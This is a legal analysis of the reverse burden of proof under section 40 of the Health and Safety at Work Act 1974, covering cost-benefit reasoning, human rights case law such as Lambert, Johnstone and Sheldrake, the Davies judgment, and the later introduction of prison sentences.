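| Permanently incapacitating injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £513 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| **Total** | | | **£9,284** |

The company can refuse to pay for a measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to this benefit. HSE has no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high. HSE uses 10 in the chemical plant example, so a measure costing up to about £93,000 might be reasonably practicable. A company that wants to use a smaller factor has to justify it.

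Suppose the company turned down a £150,000 safety system that would have removed the risk, and the plant then exploded. The system would have cost about 16 times its benefit, so the defence looks strong on these figures. At £60,000, or about six and a half times the benefit, the defence would succeed with a factor of 3 and fail with a factor of 10.

The result depends even more on the probability. If the prosecution's expert puts the chance of an explosion at 1 in 10,000 a year, the benefit rises to about £93,000. The £150,000 system then costs only 1.6 times its benefit, and the company should have bought it. Under section 40, the company has to persuade the jury that its own estimate is probably right. If the jurors can't tell which expert to believe, the company loses. Estimates for rare disasters are hard to prove because there may be few or no past accidents to check them against.

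The money values also go out of date quickly. Inflation since 2003 would take the value of preventing a death to well over £2 million. UKOPA updated the figure in its guide for pipeline operators, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP*, in January 2026. ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable", is the engineers' version of the same test. None of these numbers binds a jury, and HSE does not accept a calculation as an excuse for ignoring established good practice.

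### How the cases end

The Preston jury acquitted Electricity North West of the section 2 charge and of failing to assess the risks properly. The company had a written code that ranked the ways of working on a pole, with a mobile platform as the best, and it relied on its linesmen to assess each job on site. Flowers had used a ladder and a belt, without the line that would have stopped his fall, and had cut through the belt with his saw.

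Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can be certain that this was a successful defence under section 40. The trial judge thought the jury had found no foreseeable risk, because there were platforms at the depot and on site that the men could have used. If so, the prosecution did not meet its own burden of proof. The jury did convict the company of failing to plan the work properly, a duty that is not limited to what is reasonably practicable. The judge fined it £900,000. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction but reduced the fine, as Crimeline's *Electricity North West Ltd [2018] EWCA Crim 1944* records.

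In June 2025, an Old Bailey jury rejected the North East London NHS Foundation Trust's defence and convicted it under section 3 over the death of Alice Figueiredo, a 22-year-old patient on one of its mental health wards. She had repeatedly harmed herself with items from a communal toilet, and the prosecution said that the trust should have removed them or kept the room locked. Precautions like these cost almost nothing, so there was little expense to weigh against the risk. The jury acquitted the trust of corporate manslaughter, for which the prosecution had to prove a gross failure, and convicted the ward manager under section 7.

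Trials like these are rare. HMCPSI found that HSE prosecutes about 300 cases a year and that about 95% end in early guilty pleas. HSE reported 246 completed prosecutions in 2024/25, with a conviction rate of 96%. For the following year, *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), by the law firm Gordons, gives 250 prosecutions and a rate of 88%. DWF's *HSE statistics and falling prosecutions* says a case counts as a conviction if the defendant is guilty of at least one offence. Electricity North West would therefore count as one despite its two acquittals.

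We can learn very little from these figures about how juries treat section 40. If 95% of defendants plead guilty and 96% are convicted, then most of the other 5% avoid conviction, but the figures are too rough to rely on and some of those cases may never have reached a jury. The burden of proof may matter more before the trial. HSE's lawyers should prosecute only if they have a realistic prospect of conviction, and they have one more often when they don't have to prove what was reasonably practicable. The company's lawyers also know this when they advise it how to plead, and pleading guilty early reduces the fine.

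## When does human rights law allow a burden of proof on the defendant?

Section 40 can require a jury to convict a company despite reasonable doubt about whether the company could have done more. That seems to conflict with Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights, under which everyone charged with a crime must "be presumed innocent until proved guilty according to law". The UK ratified the Convention in 1951, but British courts could not apply it directly until the Human Rights Act 1998 came into force in October 2000. Defendants then began to challenge reverse burdens across the criminal law.

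Under section 3 of the 1998 Act, courts must interpret legislation compatibly with Convention rights so far as possible, even if that departs from what Parliament intended. A court that finds a reverse burden unfair can therefore treat a duty to "prove" something as a duty to give sufficient evidence of it. This turns a legal burden into an evidential one, which lawyers call reading down. An evidential burden does not breach Article 6(2), as the barrister Christopher Coltart explains in an article for 2 Hare Court (2023), so the argument in each case is about whether a legal burden goes too far.

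### The trunk at the airport

The starting point is a French case. Amosi Salabiaku, a Zairean living in Paris, went to the airport to collect what he said was a parcel of food from Africa. He couldn't find the parcel, but staff showed him a locked trunk with no name on it. An airline employee advised him not to risk taking the trunk, which contained 10 kilograms of cannabis, but he took it through the green customs channel anyway.

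A court in Bobigny convicted Salabiaku in 1981 of illegally importing drugs and smuggling prohibited goods, according to Human Rights and Drugs' *Case of Salabiaku v. France* (2013). The Paris Court of Appeal cleared him of the drugs offence but upheld the smuggling conviction. Under Article 392(1) of the French Customs Code, anyone possessing smuggled goods was presumed responsible for them, so the prosecution did not have to prove that he knew what was in the trunk.

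The European Court of Human Rights (1988) found no breach of Article 6(2). It reasoned that every legal system uses presumptions and that the Convention does not ban them. But states must keep them "within reasonable limits", taking account of what is at stake and preserving the rights of the defence. The French courts had stayed within those limits because they had weighed the evidence, including the airline employee's warning, rather than applying the presumption automatically. Salabiaku could also have escaped conviction by proving that circumstances beyond his control had put him in that position.

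"Reasonable limits" is a loose test, and it was left to national judges to work out what it meant for a particular statute.

### Lord Hope's three questions

The House of Lords first faced the problem in *R v Director of Public Prosecutions, ex parte Kebilene* (1999), shortly before the 1998 Act came into force. Prosecutors had charged several men with possessing items for terrorist purposes, an offence that carried up to ten years in prison. The men had to prove that their purpose was innocent. In the court below, Lord Bingham had no doubt that making defendants prove such a central point would breach the Convention.

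The House of Lords allowed the prosecution to go ahead because the men could not use judicial review to attack the decision to prosecute them. It left the Convention question open. But Lord Hope adopted three questions that a barrister, David Pannick, had suggested for deciding such cases:

- What does the prosecution have to prove before the burden passes to the accused?
- Would the accused find the point difficult to prove, or do they probably know the answer or have ready access to it?
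- What threat to society is the provision designed to combat?

Cases can look quite different under these questions. Errington Edwards, who ran the unlicensed basement bar in Brixton, only needed to produce a document that any licensee would have, whereas Salabiaku had to explain a trunk that he said was not his.

Parliament responded to the case in section 118 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes the burden evidential for a list of terrorism defences.

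### A bag of cocaine

Lord Hope's questions did not cover punishment, but it was a major factor in *R v Lambert* (2001). Steven Lambert had been carrying a bag containing 2 kilograms of cocaine and was charged with possessing it with intent to supply, for which the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

The prosecution had to prove that Lambert had the bag, that he knew there was something in it and that it contained a controlled drug. Under section 28 of the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, he then had to prove that he did not know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the contents were drugs. As the Law Gazette reported, the judge told the jury that Lambert had to prove this on the balance of probability, and the jury convicted him.

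Three of the five judges in the House of Lords, Lords Steyn, Hope and Clyde, thought that this legal burden breached Article 6(2) and interpreted it as only an evidential burden. Lord Slynn was inclined to agree and Lord Hutton dissented, as the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Matthews* (2003) explains.

Lord Steyn first considered the argument that section 28 was only a defence, so the prosecution still had to prove the whole offence. He thought the label made no difference, because a drafter can put the same fact in either the offence or the defence. He followed the Canadian Supreme Court in *R v Whyte*, which had held that a provision breaches the presumption of innocence whenever it allows a court to convict despite a reasonable doubt about guilt.

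Under the Convention, that kind of breach can still be justified. Lord Steyn accepted that the difficulty of prosecuting sophisticated drug smugglers was a good reason for some interference. But the state also had to show that nothing less than a legal burden would be enough. He was not persuaded, because prosecutors can often prove knowledge from the circumstances. If the circumstances call for an explanation and the accused offers none, a judge should quickly reject the complaint that the prosecution has not ruled out an innocent one. Under a legal burden, a jury would have to convict even if it thought Lambert's story was as likely to be true as false, and he could then go to prison for life.

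Lord Hutton thought the majority gave too little weight to practical realities. An evidential burden would not solve the prosecution's problem, because the prosecution would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what the courier knew. He relied on Lord Pearce's earlier statement that innocent people could satisfy a jury on the balance of probabilities. That is probably true of many defendants, but a courier who did not know what was in a bag may have only their own word to offer.

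Lambert's conviction still stood, because his trial took place before the 1998 Act came into force and a majority held that the Act did not apply to it. The ruling on section 28 was therefore not strictly binding, though later courts have followed it.

The courts have not extended it to every serious offence. Carrying a knife in public is a crime unless the carrier proves a good reason. In *Matthews*, police found a knife on Mark Matthews at a bus stop. He said he had taken it to a friend's flat to cut lino, and the friend confirmed that Matthews had agreed to do the job. The jury convicted him by ten votes to two.

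The Court of Appeal upheld the reverse burden, following *Lynch v DPP*. In a knife case, the prosecution must prove that the accused knew they had the knife, whereas Lambert had to disprove his knowledge of the drugs. The maximum sentence was two years, and the accused knows why they were carrying the knife. Lord Justice Pill added in *Lynch* that the burden would rarely decide the verdict, because most courts would simply judge whether the reason was good.

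### The misdirected parcel

In October 1997, a woman received a box of 519 compact discs that Robert Johnstone had posted to her by mistake. She told a record company, and police searched his home and seized about 500 more discs and cassettes. According to the House of Lords' judgment in *R v Johnstone* (2003), an investigator considered most of the discs bootlegs, or copies of unlawful recordings of live performances.

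The discs carried the performers' names. Leading performers often register their names as trade marks, so prosecutors charged Johnstone under section 92 of the Trade Marks Act 1994, which carries up to ten years in prison. The accused has a defence if they show that they believed, on reasonable grounds, that they were not infringing a registered trade mark.

Johnstone won his appeal on a different point. As Pinsent Masons reported, the prosecution had to show that the names indicated the trade origin of the discs, and the names might only have identified the performer. But Lord Nicholls, with the agreement of the other judges, also considered the defence. He concluded that it placed a legal burden on the accused and that this was compatible with Article 6(2).

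Lord Nicholls saw a paradox in these cases, one he took from the South African judge Albie Sachs. The more serious the crime, the stronger the public's interest in convicting the guilty, but the greater the accused's need for protection. He thought a court could do no more than require "a compelling reason" for denying someone the normal benefit of the presumption of innocence, and that a heavier possible sentence called for a more compelling reason.

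Lord Nicholls found a compelling reason to put the burden on the defendant in trade mark cases. Traders know that counterfeits are common, and they can protect themselves by using reputable suppliers and keeping records. They also know whether they believed the goods were genuine, and why. Investigators often can't trace the supplier, and a supplier of fakes is unlikely to help if they do. Lord Nicholls feared that the authorities would bring fewer cases if they had to prove dishonesty.

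### Lambert or Johnstone?

Lord Steyn and Lord Nicholls worried about convicting people despite a reasonable doubt, but they gave different weight to Parliament's choice. Lord Steyn expected the state to show that a legal burden was necessary. Lord Nicholls said that Parliament was mainly responsible for deciding what makes up an offence, and that a court should disagree only if Parliament had clearly given too little importance to the presumption of innocence. A reverse burden that is useful but not strictly necessary would probably fail under Lord Steyn's approach but might well survive under Lord Nicholls's.

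In April 2004, the Court of Appeal tried to settle the matter in *Attorney General's Reference (No 1 of 2004)*. Five judges sat instead of the usual three, led by the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Woolf, and gave general guidance for the criminal courts, according to LCCSA's *Attorney General's Reference (No.1 of 2004)* (2004), a note by a London solicitors' association. The judges saw a real difference between the two decisions and preferred *Johnstone*. They told lower courts to strongly discourage lawyers from citing anything except *Johnstone* and the new guidance. Courts were to assume Parliament would not have made an exception to the normal rule without good reason.

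The guidance lasted less than six months in that form. In October 2004, the House of Lords decided *Sheldrake v DPP* together with *Attorney General's Reference (No 4 of 2002)*. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading speech, held that *Lambert* and *Johnstone* were both authoritative and that they differed in emphasis because they dealt with different subject matter. He also doubted the assumption that Parliament has good reasons when it reverses the burden of proof, because it could lead a court to give the statute too much weight and the presumption of innocence too little.

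Lord Bingham's explanation is only partly convincing. The subject matter did differ, since a trader chooses what to stock while a courier may never look inside the bag. But Lord Nicholls's remarks about Parliament were general and had little to do with trade marks. On how far to defer to Parliament, Lord Bingham was closer to *Lambert*, and he was willing to override Parliament's choice in one of the two appeals before him.

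### The parked car and the stowaway

In February 2001, police found Sheldrake in his car in a public place with too much alcohol in his breath. Magistrates convicted him of being in charge of a vehicle while over the limit, an offence with a maximum sentence of three months in prison. Under section 5(2) of the Road Traffic Act 1988, he could have avoided conviction by proving there was no likelihood of his driving while he remained over the limit.

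The Divisional Court, which heard his first appeal, thought that the likelihood of driving was the essence of the offence, because nobody would mind a drunk person sitting in a parked car if there were no chance of it moving. It therefore concluded that the prosecution should have had to prove that likelihood, and read the burden down. The House of Lords unanimously reversed that decision.

*Sheldrake, Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof* (Glover, 2006) sets out the history that persuaded the Lords. An Act of 1872 made it an offence to be drunk in charge of a carriage, horse, cattle or steam engine, and a 1930 Act did the same for motor vehicles. Parliament did not add the defence until 1956, so for 84 years being drunk in charge was an offence whether or not the person was likely to drive. Lord Carswell called the defence an "escape route" that was quite easy to take in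 a genuine case, because the driver is best placed to know whether they were likely to drive.

Glover agrees with the result but thinks the Lords paid too little attention to the Divisional Court's argument. That argument has a long academic history. The legal scholar Julius Stone pointed out that "all animals have four legs except gorillas" means the same as "all animals which are not gorillas have four legs". If an exception is only a matter of wording, moving it into a defence should not change who has to prove it.

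Glover replies that an exception can reflect a real moral disagreement. Some people think abortion is wrong in general but excusable on medical grounds, while others think it is wrong only when it isn't performed by a doctor acting on such grounds. The two groups might write nearly the same law, but they disagree about what needs an excuse. Likewise, the Lords thought that being drunk in charge of a car was already wrong, whereas the Divisional Court thought the wrong was the risk of driving. This is a good answer to Stone, but it doesn't fully answer Lord Steyn. Magistrates may still have to convict a driver who fails to prove the defence, even if they doubt that there was any danger. Lord Bingham was prepared to assume that this infringed the presumption of innocence, but he upheld the burden because he considered it reasonable.

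The other appeal concerned a man known as A, whom prosecutors charged under section 11 of the Terrorism Act 2000 with belonging, and professing to belong, to a banned organisation. The maximum sentence was ten years in prison. To use the defence, he had to prove that the organisation was not yet banned when he last joined it or began to profess membership, and that he had taken no part in its activities while it was banned.

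The House of Lords read this down to an evidential burden by three votes to two. *Evidential or legal burdens on the defence* (2004), a New Zealand commentary, reproduces Lord Bingham's reasons. The offence was so broad that it could catch a blameless person, such as someone who joined a group when it was lawful and then took no further part in it. Proving inactivity might be "all but impossible", because terrorist organisations don't keep minutes and their other members are unlikely to testify. A's own word would have carried little weight, because he had called himself Palestinian at one time and Jordanian at another, an immigration adjudicator had decided he was Moroccan, and the trial judge thought he might be a fantasist. If he failed to prove the defence, the court would have to convict.

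Parliament had clearly wanted a legal burden, since it left section 11 off the list of evidential burdens in section 118 of the same Act. But the majority thought that section 3 of the Human Rights Act allowed them to read section 11 as imposing only an evidential burden. The two dissenting judges, Lord Rodger and Lord Carswell, accepted Lord Bingham's statement of the law but disagreed about how it applied to section 11.

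### The huntsman

The High Court's decision in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Wright* (2009) shows that a reverse burden can be incompatible with human rights law even if the maximum penalty is small, though a prosecutor might reasonably have expected otherwise after *Lambert*.

In 2006, magistrates fined Anthony Wright, huntsman of the Exmoor Foxhounds, £500 under the Hunting Act 2004. The Act makes it an offence to hunt a wild mammal with a dog unless the hunting is exempt. The maximum fine is £5,000, and a court can also order forfeiture of dogs and vehicles. Flushing a fox out of cover is exempt if it meets five conditions. One of them requires reasonable steps to ensure that a competent person shoots the fox dead as soon as possible.

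Wright appealed to the Crown Court, which put the burden of proof on the prosecution and acquitted him. One fox had got past a boundary fence and run almost directly away from the marksman. The court was not sure that Wright had failed to take reasonable steps.

The prosecution argued in the High Court that Wright should have had to prove the exemption, describing the offence as regulatory, with a modest penalty and little stigma. The judges disagreed and warned that "chipping away at a fundamental principle of the criminal law has obvious dangers". They also reversed Lord Nicholls's paradox, reasoning that the public has less interest in convicting people of less serious crimes, so there is less need for a reverse burden. They admitted that such arguments could become "word games" and gave more weight to the practical effects.

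The prosecution could enforce the Hunting Act without placing a legal burden on the defendant, because it could win by disproving any one of the five conditions, for example by showing that the hunt had used more than two dogs. A defendant with a legal burden would have to prove all five. The judges thought it could be onerous to prove that reasonable steps had been taken to have a fox shot, a task somewhat like an employer's under section 40. They held that the Act imposed only an evidential burden, and said they would have read down a legal burden if it had imposed one.

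The decision did not rule out every legal burden on a hunter. A separate section of the Act makes it a defence to show a reasonable belief that the hunting was exempt, and nobody challenged the legal burden it places on the defendant. Wright had satisfied the Crown Court that he held such a belief, so he would have been acquitted whoever had to prove the exemption.

The table ranks the English cases by the maximum penalty at the time.

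| Case | Offence | Maximum penalty | What the accused had to prove | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lambert* (2001) | Possessing drugs with intent to supply | Life | No knowledge or suspicion of drugs, and no reason for any | Read down | Risk of a life sentence despite doubt about knowledge |
| *Johnstone* (2003) | Trade mark infringement | 10 years | Reasonable belief that there was no infringement | Upheld | Traders can check their suppliers and know their own reasons |
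| *Reference No 4 of 2002* (2004) | Membership of a banned organisation | 10 years | Joined before the ban and inactive since | Read down | Could catch blameless people, who might be unable to prove it |
| *Matthews* (2003) | Carrying a knife in public | 2 years | Good reason or lawful authority | Upheld | Carrier knows the reason |
| *Sheldrake* (2004) | Being drunk in charge of a car | 3 months | No likelihood of driving while over the limit | Upheld | Already blameworthy, and the driver knows best |
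| *Wright* (2009) | Hunting with dogs | £5,000 fine | Hunting was exempt | Evidential burden only | Hard to prove, and a legal burden was unnecessary |

The penalty does not reliably predict the result. Courts reached different results on the two offences with a ten-year maximum, and they gave more protection to a defendant facing only a fine than to one facing three months in prison.

### What a court weighs now

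Coltart writes that the early cases turned largely on how serious the offence was, and that the analysis has since become more sophisticated. A court first decides whether the statute imposes a legal burden at all, which is often obvious from words such as "it is a defence to prove". If it does, the court asks whether the burden has a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. The main considerations are:

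- how much the prosecution has to prove first, and whether that already shows blameworthy conduct;
- how closely the point left to the accused is connected with moral blame;
- whether the accused knows the relevant facts or can easily get evidence of them;
- how much harder enforcement would be with only an evidential burden;
- how severe the punishment could be;
- what danger or other harm the offence is meant to prevent;
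- whether the court can still assess all the evidence and the accused has a real opportunity to answer the case.

Difficulty in proving a fact can justify moving the burden to the defendant only if the prosecution would really face that difficulty. In *R v Keogh* (2007), a Crown servant charged under the Official Secrets Act 1989 had to prove that he neither knew nor had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure would be damaging. The Court of Appeal read this down because prosecutors could prove what he knew from the nature of the material and the surrounding facts. It also thought the trial would be badly unbalanced if the prosecution could wait for him to give evidence before presenting its own case on his state of mind.

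Lord Bingham said that no "rule of thumb" could settle whether a reverse burden was justified, and that a court had to look at the particular provision in its circumstances. This approach makes results hard to predict. *Reconciling Reverse Burdens of Proof with the Presumption of Innocence* (Allen, 2021) rejects case-by-case balancing altogether, but the courts have kept to it. When a company challenged section 40 in *R v AH Ltd* in 2021, the Court of Appeal also had to consider its own decision in *Davies*, which had upheld the section in December 2002, after *Lambert* but before *Johnstone* and *Sheldrake*.

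## Why did the Court of Appeal uphold section 40 in Davies?

David Davies ran a plant hire firm. One day he told a self-employed subcontractor that there was no more work and he could go home. Davies then shouted to an employee to bring a JCB digger to the workshop and park it close to the truck he was working on. The employee reversed with a restricted view behind him, and the JCB crushed the subcontractor to death against the truck.

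Davies stood trial at Sheffield Crown Court under section 3. According to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, he argued that his shouted instruction and the JCB's flashing lights should have alerted the man to the danger, so he had done all that was reasonably practicable. The judge refused to read section 40 down and told the jury that Davies had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that he could not reasonably have done more. The jury convicted him, and the court fined him £15,000 and ordered him to pay more than £22,000 in costs. Davies appealed on the burden of proof.

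### The judge who disagreed

Crown Court judges had given conflicting rulings on this point. On 17 May 2002, seven months before the Court of Appeal decided Davies's case, Judge Robertshaw ruled in *HSE v Klockner Moeller Ltd* that section 40 placed only an evidential burden on the defendant. The company faced a charge under section 6, which covers those who design, make or supply equipment for use at work.

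CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* sets out the judge's reasons. He thought that failing to take reasonably practicable steps was "the very essence and substance" of the offence. If the company had to disprove that failure, the prosecution would have to prove only formal matters that nobody disputed, and the company would in effect have to establish its innocence. Following *Lambert*, he asked whether this was proportionate and saw no "pressing social need" for it.

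He also noticed that the prosecution had already described in some detail the steps it thought the company should have taken. He saw no injustice in making the prosecution prove what it was willing and able to allege.

In the House of Lords in *Nimmo*, Lord Reid and Lord Pearson wanted the burden of proof to fall on the same side in civil and criminal cases. Judge Robertshaw was content for employers to keep the burden when a worker sued for compensation, but he thought a different rule was right when the outcome was punishment.

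HSE said it would appeal, because the ruling would have required it to prepare more evidence for every prosecution of this kind. But Davies's appeal settled the matter.

### The reasoning, step by step

Lord Justice Tuckey gave the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* on 18 December 2002. He began with the wording of section 40, "it shall be for the accused to prove", which he thought clearly imposed a legal burden. The wording could not settle the question, because the drugs statute in *Lambert* also used the word "prove" and the House of Lords had still reduced the burden to an evidential one.

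He then considered the offence itself and read section 3 as imposing a qualified duty, which an employer breaches only by failing to do what is reasonably practicable. If Parliament had instead created an absolute duty to keep people safe, with reasonable practicability as a separate excuse, the prosecution would have proved the whole offence by proving the danger. His reading is close to Lord Reid's dissenting argument in *Nimmo*, and it meant accepting that section 40 makes "some inroad into the presumption of innocence".

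Lord Justice Tuckey called reasonable practicability a "defence" throughout the rest of his judgment. The care home company that challenged section 40 in *R v AH Ltd* later complained about this, with some reason. But the slip probably did little harm, because he had said his concern was that a jury could convict Davies without being sure that Davies could reasonably have done more, not whether the defendant had to disprove part of the offence.

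As in *Lambert*, the state therefore had to justify the rule and show that it went no further than necessary. But Lord Justice Tuckey added that a court should give "due regard" to Parliament's choice, particularly on social or economic policy.

European law gave him some support. A 1989 directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to work", and it did not oblige member states to excuse employers for accidents caused by events beyond their control. Britain could therefore have imposed an absolute duty, and section 40 is part of a milder law than that because employers have a way out. But an absolute duty, though harsh on blameless employers, would not have raised the objection he had identified. A jury would still have had to be sure of everything that made the defendant guilty, which section 40 does not require.

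To decide whether the balance was fair, he used Lord Hope's three questions from *Kebilene*: what the prosecution must prove first, how hard the defendant's task is, and what threat the law addresses. For the third, he relied on accident statistics, as Glover notes. These show why workplaces need regulating, but they are little help in deciding who should have to prove what. The company in *AH Ltd* pointed out that about 160,000 people were injured on the roads in 2018, and prosecutors still have to prove that a driver was dangerous or careless.

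### The five grounds

In *AH Ltd*, the Court of Appeal summarised the reasons in *Davies* for finding the legal burden justified, necessary and proportionate:

- **Choice.** The Act regulates work and business. Duty-holders have chosen to take part, probably for gain, and are in charge of the activity, so they must be taken to accept the controls that come with it.
- **What the prosecution proves first.** It must show that the defendant owed the duty and that the safety standard was breached, which under section 3 means that someone was exposed to a risk.
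- **Knowledge.** The defendant knows the facts it needs to rely on, so they should not be difficult to prove.
- **The focus of the trial.** With only an evidential burden, the trial would concentrate on what the regulator said should have been done. Parliament wanted it to concentrate on what the defendant did or should have done. In complicated cases, the defendant might also be the only one with the relevant expertise.
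- **No prison.** Davies could be fined but not jailed.

### Would the trial really change its focus?

Suppose Davies had borne only an evidential burden. He tells the jury about the shout and the flashing lights, and the judge decides that this is enough to raise the issue. The prosecution must then make the jury sure that he could reasonably have done more. In practice, it has to name a precaution, such as posting someone behind the JCB to guide the driver. Davies can focus on attacking that suggestion, and if he raises a reasonable doubt about it, the jury must acquit him unless the prosecution can prove that he could reasonably have taken some other precaution.

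With a legal burden, the defendant has to defend his precautions as a whole, even against alternatives the prosecutor never mentioned. So the burden affects who has to identify the missing precaution, and Lord Justice Tuckey was right about that much.

But prosecutors usually name precautions anyway. They did so in *Klockner Moeller*, and HSE advises them to. Another reason to name them is that the sentence may depend on how far the defendant fell short of what was reasonably practicable. The company in *AH Ltd* argued that defendants are routinely cross-examined about measures they did not take, and that both sides call experts in almost every case. If so, most trials already focus on what the regulator thinks the defendant should have done, and an evidential burden would change them much less than *Davies* suggests.

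The court's reliance on Parliament's intention is also rather circular. Parliament plainly intended defendants to justify their conduct, since section 40 requires them to. The court had to decide whether this requirement was compatible with the presumption of innocence, and restating Parliament's intention does not help answer that.

A better version of the argument concerns what happens before an accident. If prosecutors always had to prove a specific failure, a business might wait for the regulator to tell it what to do instead of working out its own precautions. That is a real concern, but an evidential burden would leave the duty unchanged, and a business that waited would still be breaking the law, although it would be harder to convict.

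How much harder depends on the charge. Under section 6, prosecutors have to identify the breach anyway, as Lord Hope later confirmed in *Chargot*. A trial like *Klockner Moeller* would therefore focus on specific failures whoever had the burden of proof, so the argument about focus has very little force there. Section 40 still applies to section 6 too.

The argument is stronger under sections 2 and 3 when nobody knows what went wrong, as in *Chargot*. If the defendants there had borne only an evidential burden, prosecutors would have had to make the jury sure that fixing at least one of the site's shortcomings was a reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk.

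Complicated technology could cause similar problems. A regulator may be able to show that a chemical process was dangerous without knowing enough to design a safer one. This was probably Lord Justice Tuckey's best point about the trial, but it is the knowledge argument again. It also did not apply to Davies's own case, because a prosecutor does not need special expertise to suggest checking that a yard is clear before a JCB reverses into it.

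### The passage Lord Hope doubted

In paragraph 26 of *Davies*, Lord Justice Tuckey said that proving the duty and the breach "is not a formality". He may have had in mind Judge Robertshaw's complaint, which said almost the opposite. Lord Justice Tuckey said, for example, that there might be a real issue about whether the defendant had breached the safety standard "where the cause of an accident is unknown or debatable".

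This would have been very useful to the defendants in *Chargot*. If the prosecution can fail to prove a breach because the cause is unknown, a death that nobody saw or could explain might not have been enough to make the defendants prove a defence.

Lord Hope approved the result in *Davies* and said the court had reached it "essentially for the right reasons", but he had difficulty with some of the reasoning in paragraph 26, particularly the third sentence. Green explains that Lord Hope thought the injury itself "demonstrates that the employer failed to ensure his health and safety". On that view, the cause of an accident is only one kind of evidence of a risk, and the prosecution does not have to establish the cause.

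The correction makes sense, because the offence does not require an accident. But it weakens one of the five grounds, because a reverse burden is easier to justify when the prosecution must prove more before the burden moves. After *Chargot*, a prosecutor whose case involves an injury may have to prove little more than the injury and the defendant's connection with it, which is close to what Judge Robertshaw had objected to. Prosecutors still have more to prove if nobody was hurt or if the defendant denies owing the duty.

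Lord Hope did not think this made the burden disproportionate. He upheld it "for the other reasons" given in *Davies*, so its justification now depends more on those reasons.

### Which grounds matter most?

Lord Justice Tuckey called the absence of a prison sentence "undoubtedly an important factor". Parliament has since made prison possible, and Lord Hope knew this when he approved *Davies*, so the rule no longer depends on that factor. The arguments about focus and prior proof are also weaker than they first looked, so the result depends mainly on the defendant's choice and knowledge.

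Glover considers choice central to the decision and treats the defendant's knowledge as a further factor. Lord Hope gave a similar explanation in *Chargot*. He thought employers were more like the traders in *Johnstone* than a courier like Lambert, because they could reasonably be expected to accept the principles behind sections 2 and 3 and to have the means of meeting them. *Don't mention rights* (2008), a New Zealand legal commentary, quotes his explanation in full.

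An employer's choice to enter a dangerous trade can help explain why it is fair to require proof from the employer, but not why it is necessary, because the employer could still be easy to prosecute with the burden of proof on the prosecution. In *Davies*, the Court of Appeal held that placing the legal burden on the defendant was necessary as well as fair. Its reason for finding it necessary was mostly that defendants know things regulators don't. Lord Justice Tuckey said that the defendant would "in reality" remain the only person who really knew what it had done to avoid the risk, and when.

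Lord Justice Tuckey was worried about complex cases in which the prosecution could not say what the company should have done. In the case before Judge Robertshaw, the prosecution could already say this, but the rule Lord Justice Tuckey upheld applies to both kinds of case.

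## Does the rule still stand now that defendants can be imprisoned?

When the Court of Appeal upheld section 40 in 2002, David Davies faced at most a fine. As CMS summarises the judgment, a conviction under the 1974 Act might be newsworthy, but it did not have the consequences of one for a truly criminal offence. Today a court could send someone in Davies's position to prison for two years.

### What changed after Davies

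The Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 became law on 16 October 2008 and applies to offences committed from 16 January 2009. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Notes: Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008* (2008), a review by two government departments and HSE first proposed the changes in 1999. The changes were meant to deter people tempted to break the law and to let courts punish offenders appropriately.

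For breaches of the general duties in sections 2, 3, 4 and 6, the maximum penalties changed as follows:

| Court | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Magistrates' court | £20,000 fine | 6 months in prison, a £20,000 fine, or both |
| Crown Court | Unlimited fine | 2 years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both |

The new law let magistrates imprison defendants for up to 12 months, but courts in England and Wales had to read this as six months until another provision came into force. The £20,000 limit on fines for companies now applies only to offences committed before 12 March 2015, according to *Health and safety enforcement penalties*, guidance from the rail safety regulator, ORR.

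Even before the 2008 Act, courts could imprison people for a few offences under the 1974 Act. An employer who defied an inspector's order to stop a dangerous activity faced up to two years in prison, while one whose breach of a general duty killed somebody faced only a fine under the Act. The 2008 Act removed this oddity by making prison available for most health and safety offences.

The Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 did not change section 40. A court inclined to defer to Parliament might take this as a decision to keep the reverse burden even with prison at stake, especially as *Davies* had drawn attention to the point. But the government's notes on the 2008 Act discuss only penalties and which courts can try each offence, so the lack of change is weak evidence that Parliament considered the burden of proof at all.

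### How many people go to prison?

In 2019/20, about 8% of health and safety convictions led to immediate imprisonment, according to HSE figures that Green cites. The share was 31% when suspended and community sentences are included. The British Safety Council's *HSE flags fall in convictions for safety breaches as concern* reported that 44 HSE prosecutions ended in custodial sentences or community service orders the year before.

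Many of these sentences did not involve section 40. The totals can include workers convicted under section 7, where the prosecution has to prove every element of the offence. In October 2026, for example, the recovery driver Sean Baker received a 14-week suspended sentence after pleading guilty under section 7 to failing to secure a vehicle properly on a steep hill. HSE said that a member of the public who stepped in to help suffered life-changing injuries.

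Most other defendants plead guilty too. Very few people can have gone to prison after being convicted by a jury that was unsure whether they could reasonably have done more, though nobody can count them. But the possibility of prison also affects people who never reach a jury. A small employer whose lawyer explains section 40 and the two-year maximum has a strong reason to plead guilty and hope for a lighter sentence.

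### Lord Hope's brief answer

The House of Lords decided *Chargot* on 10 December 2008, after the new penalties had become law but before they applied to any offence. The trial court had fined the director, George Ruttle, £75,000 and ordered him to pay £100,000 in costs, according to CMS. It could not have jailed him for an accident in 2003, so the Lords were considering penalties that did not apply to the case before them.

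In two sentences, Lord Hope noted that the penalties for individuals had increased and said that, given the purpose of the legislation, the increase did not make the reverse burden disproportionate.

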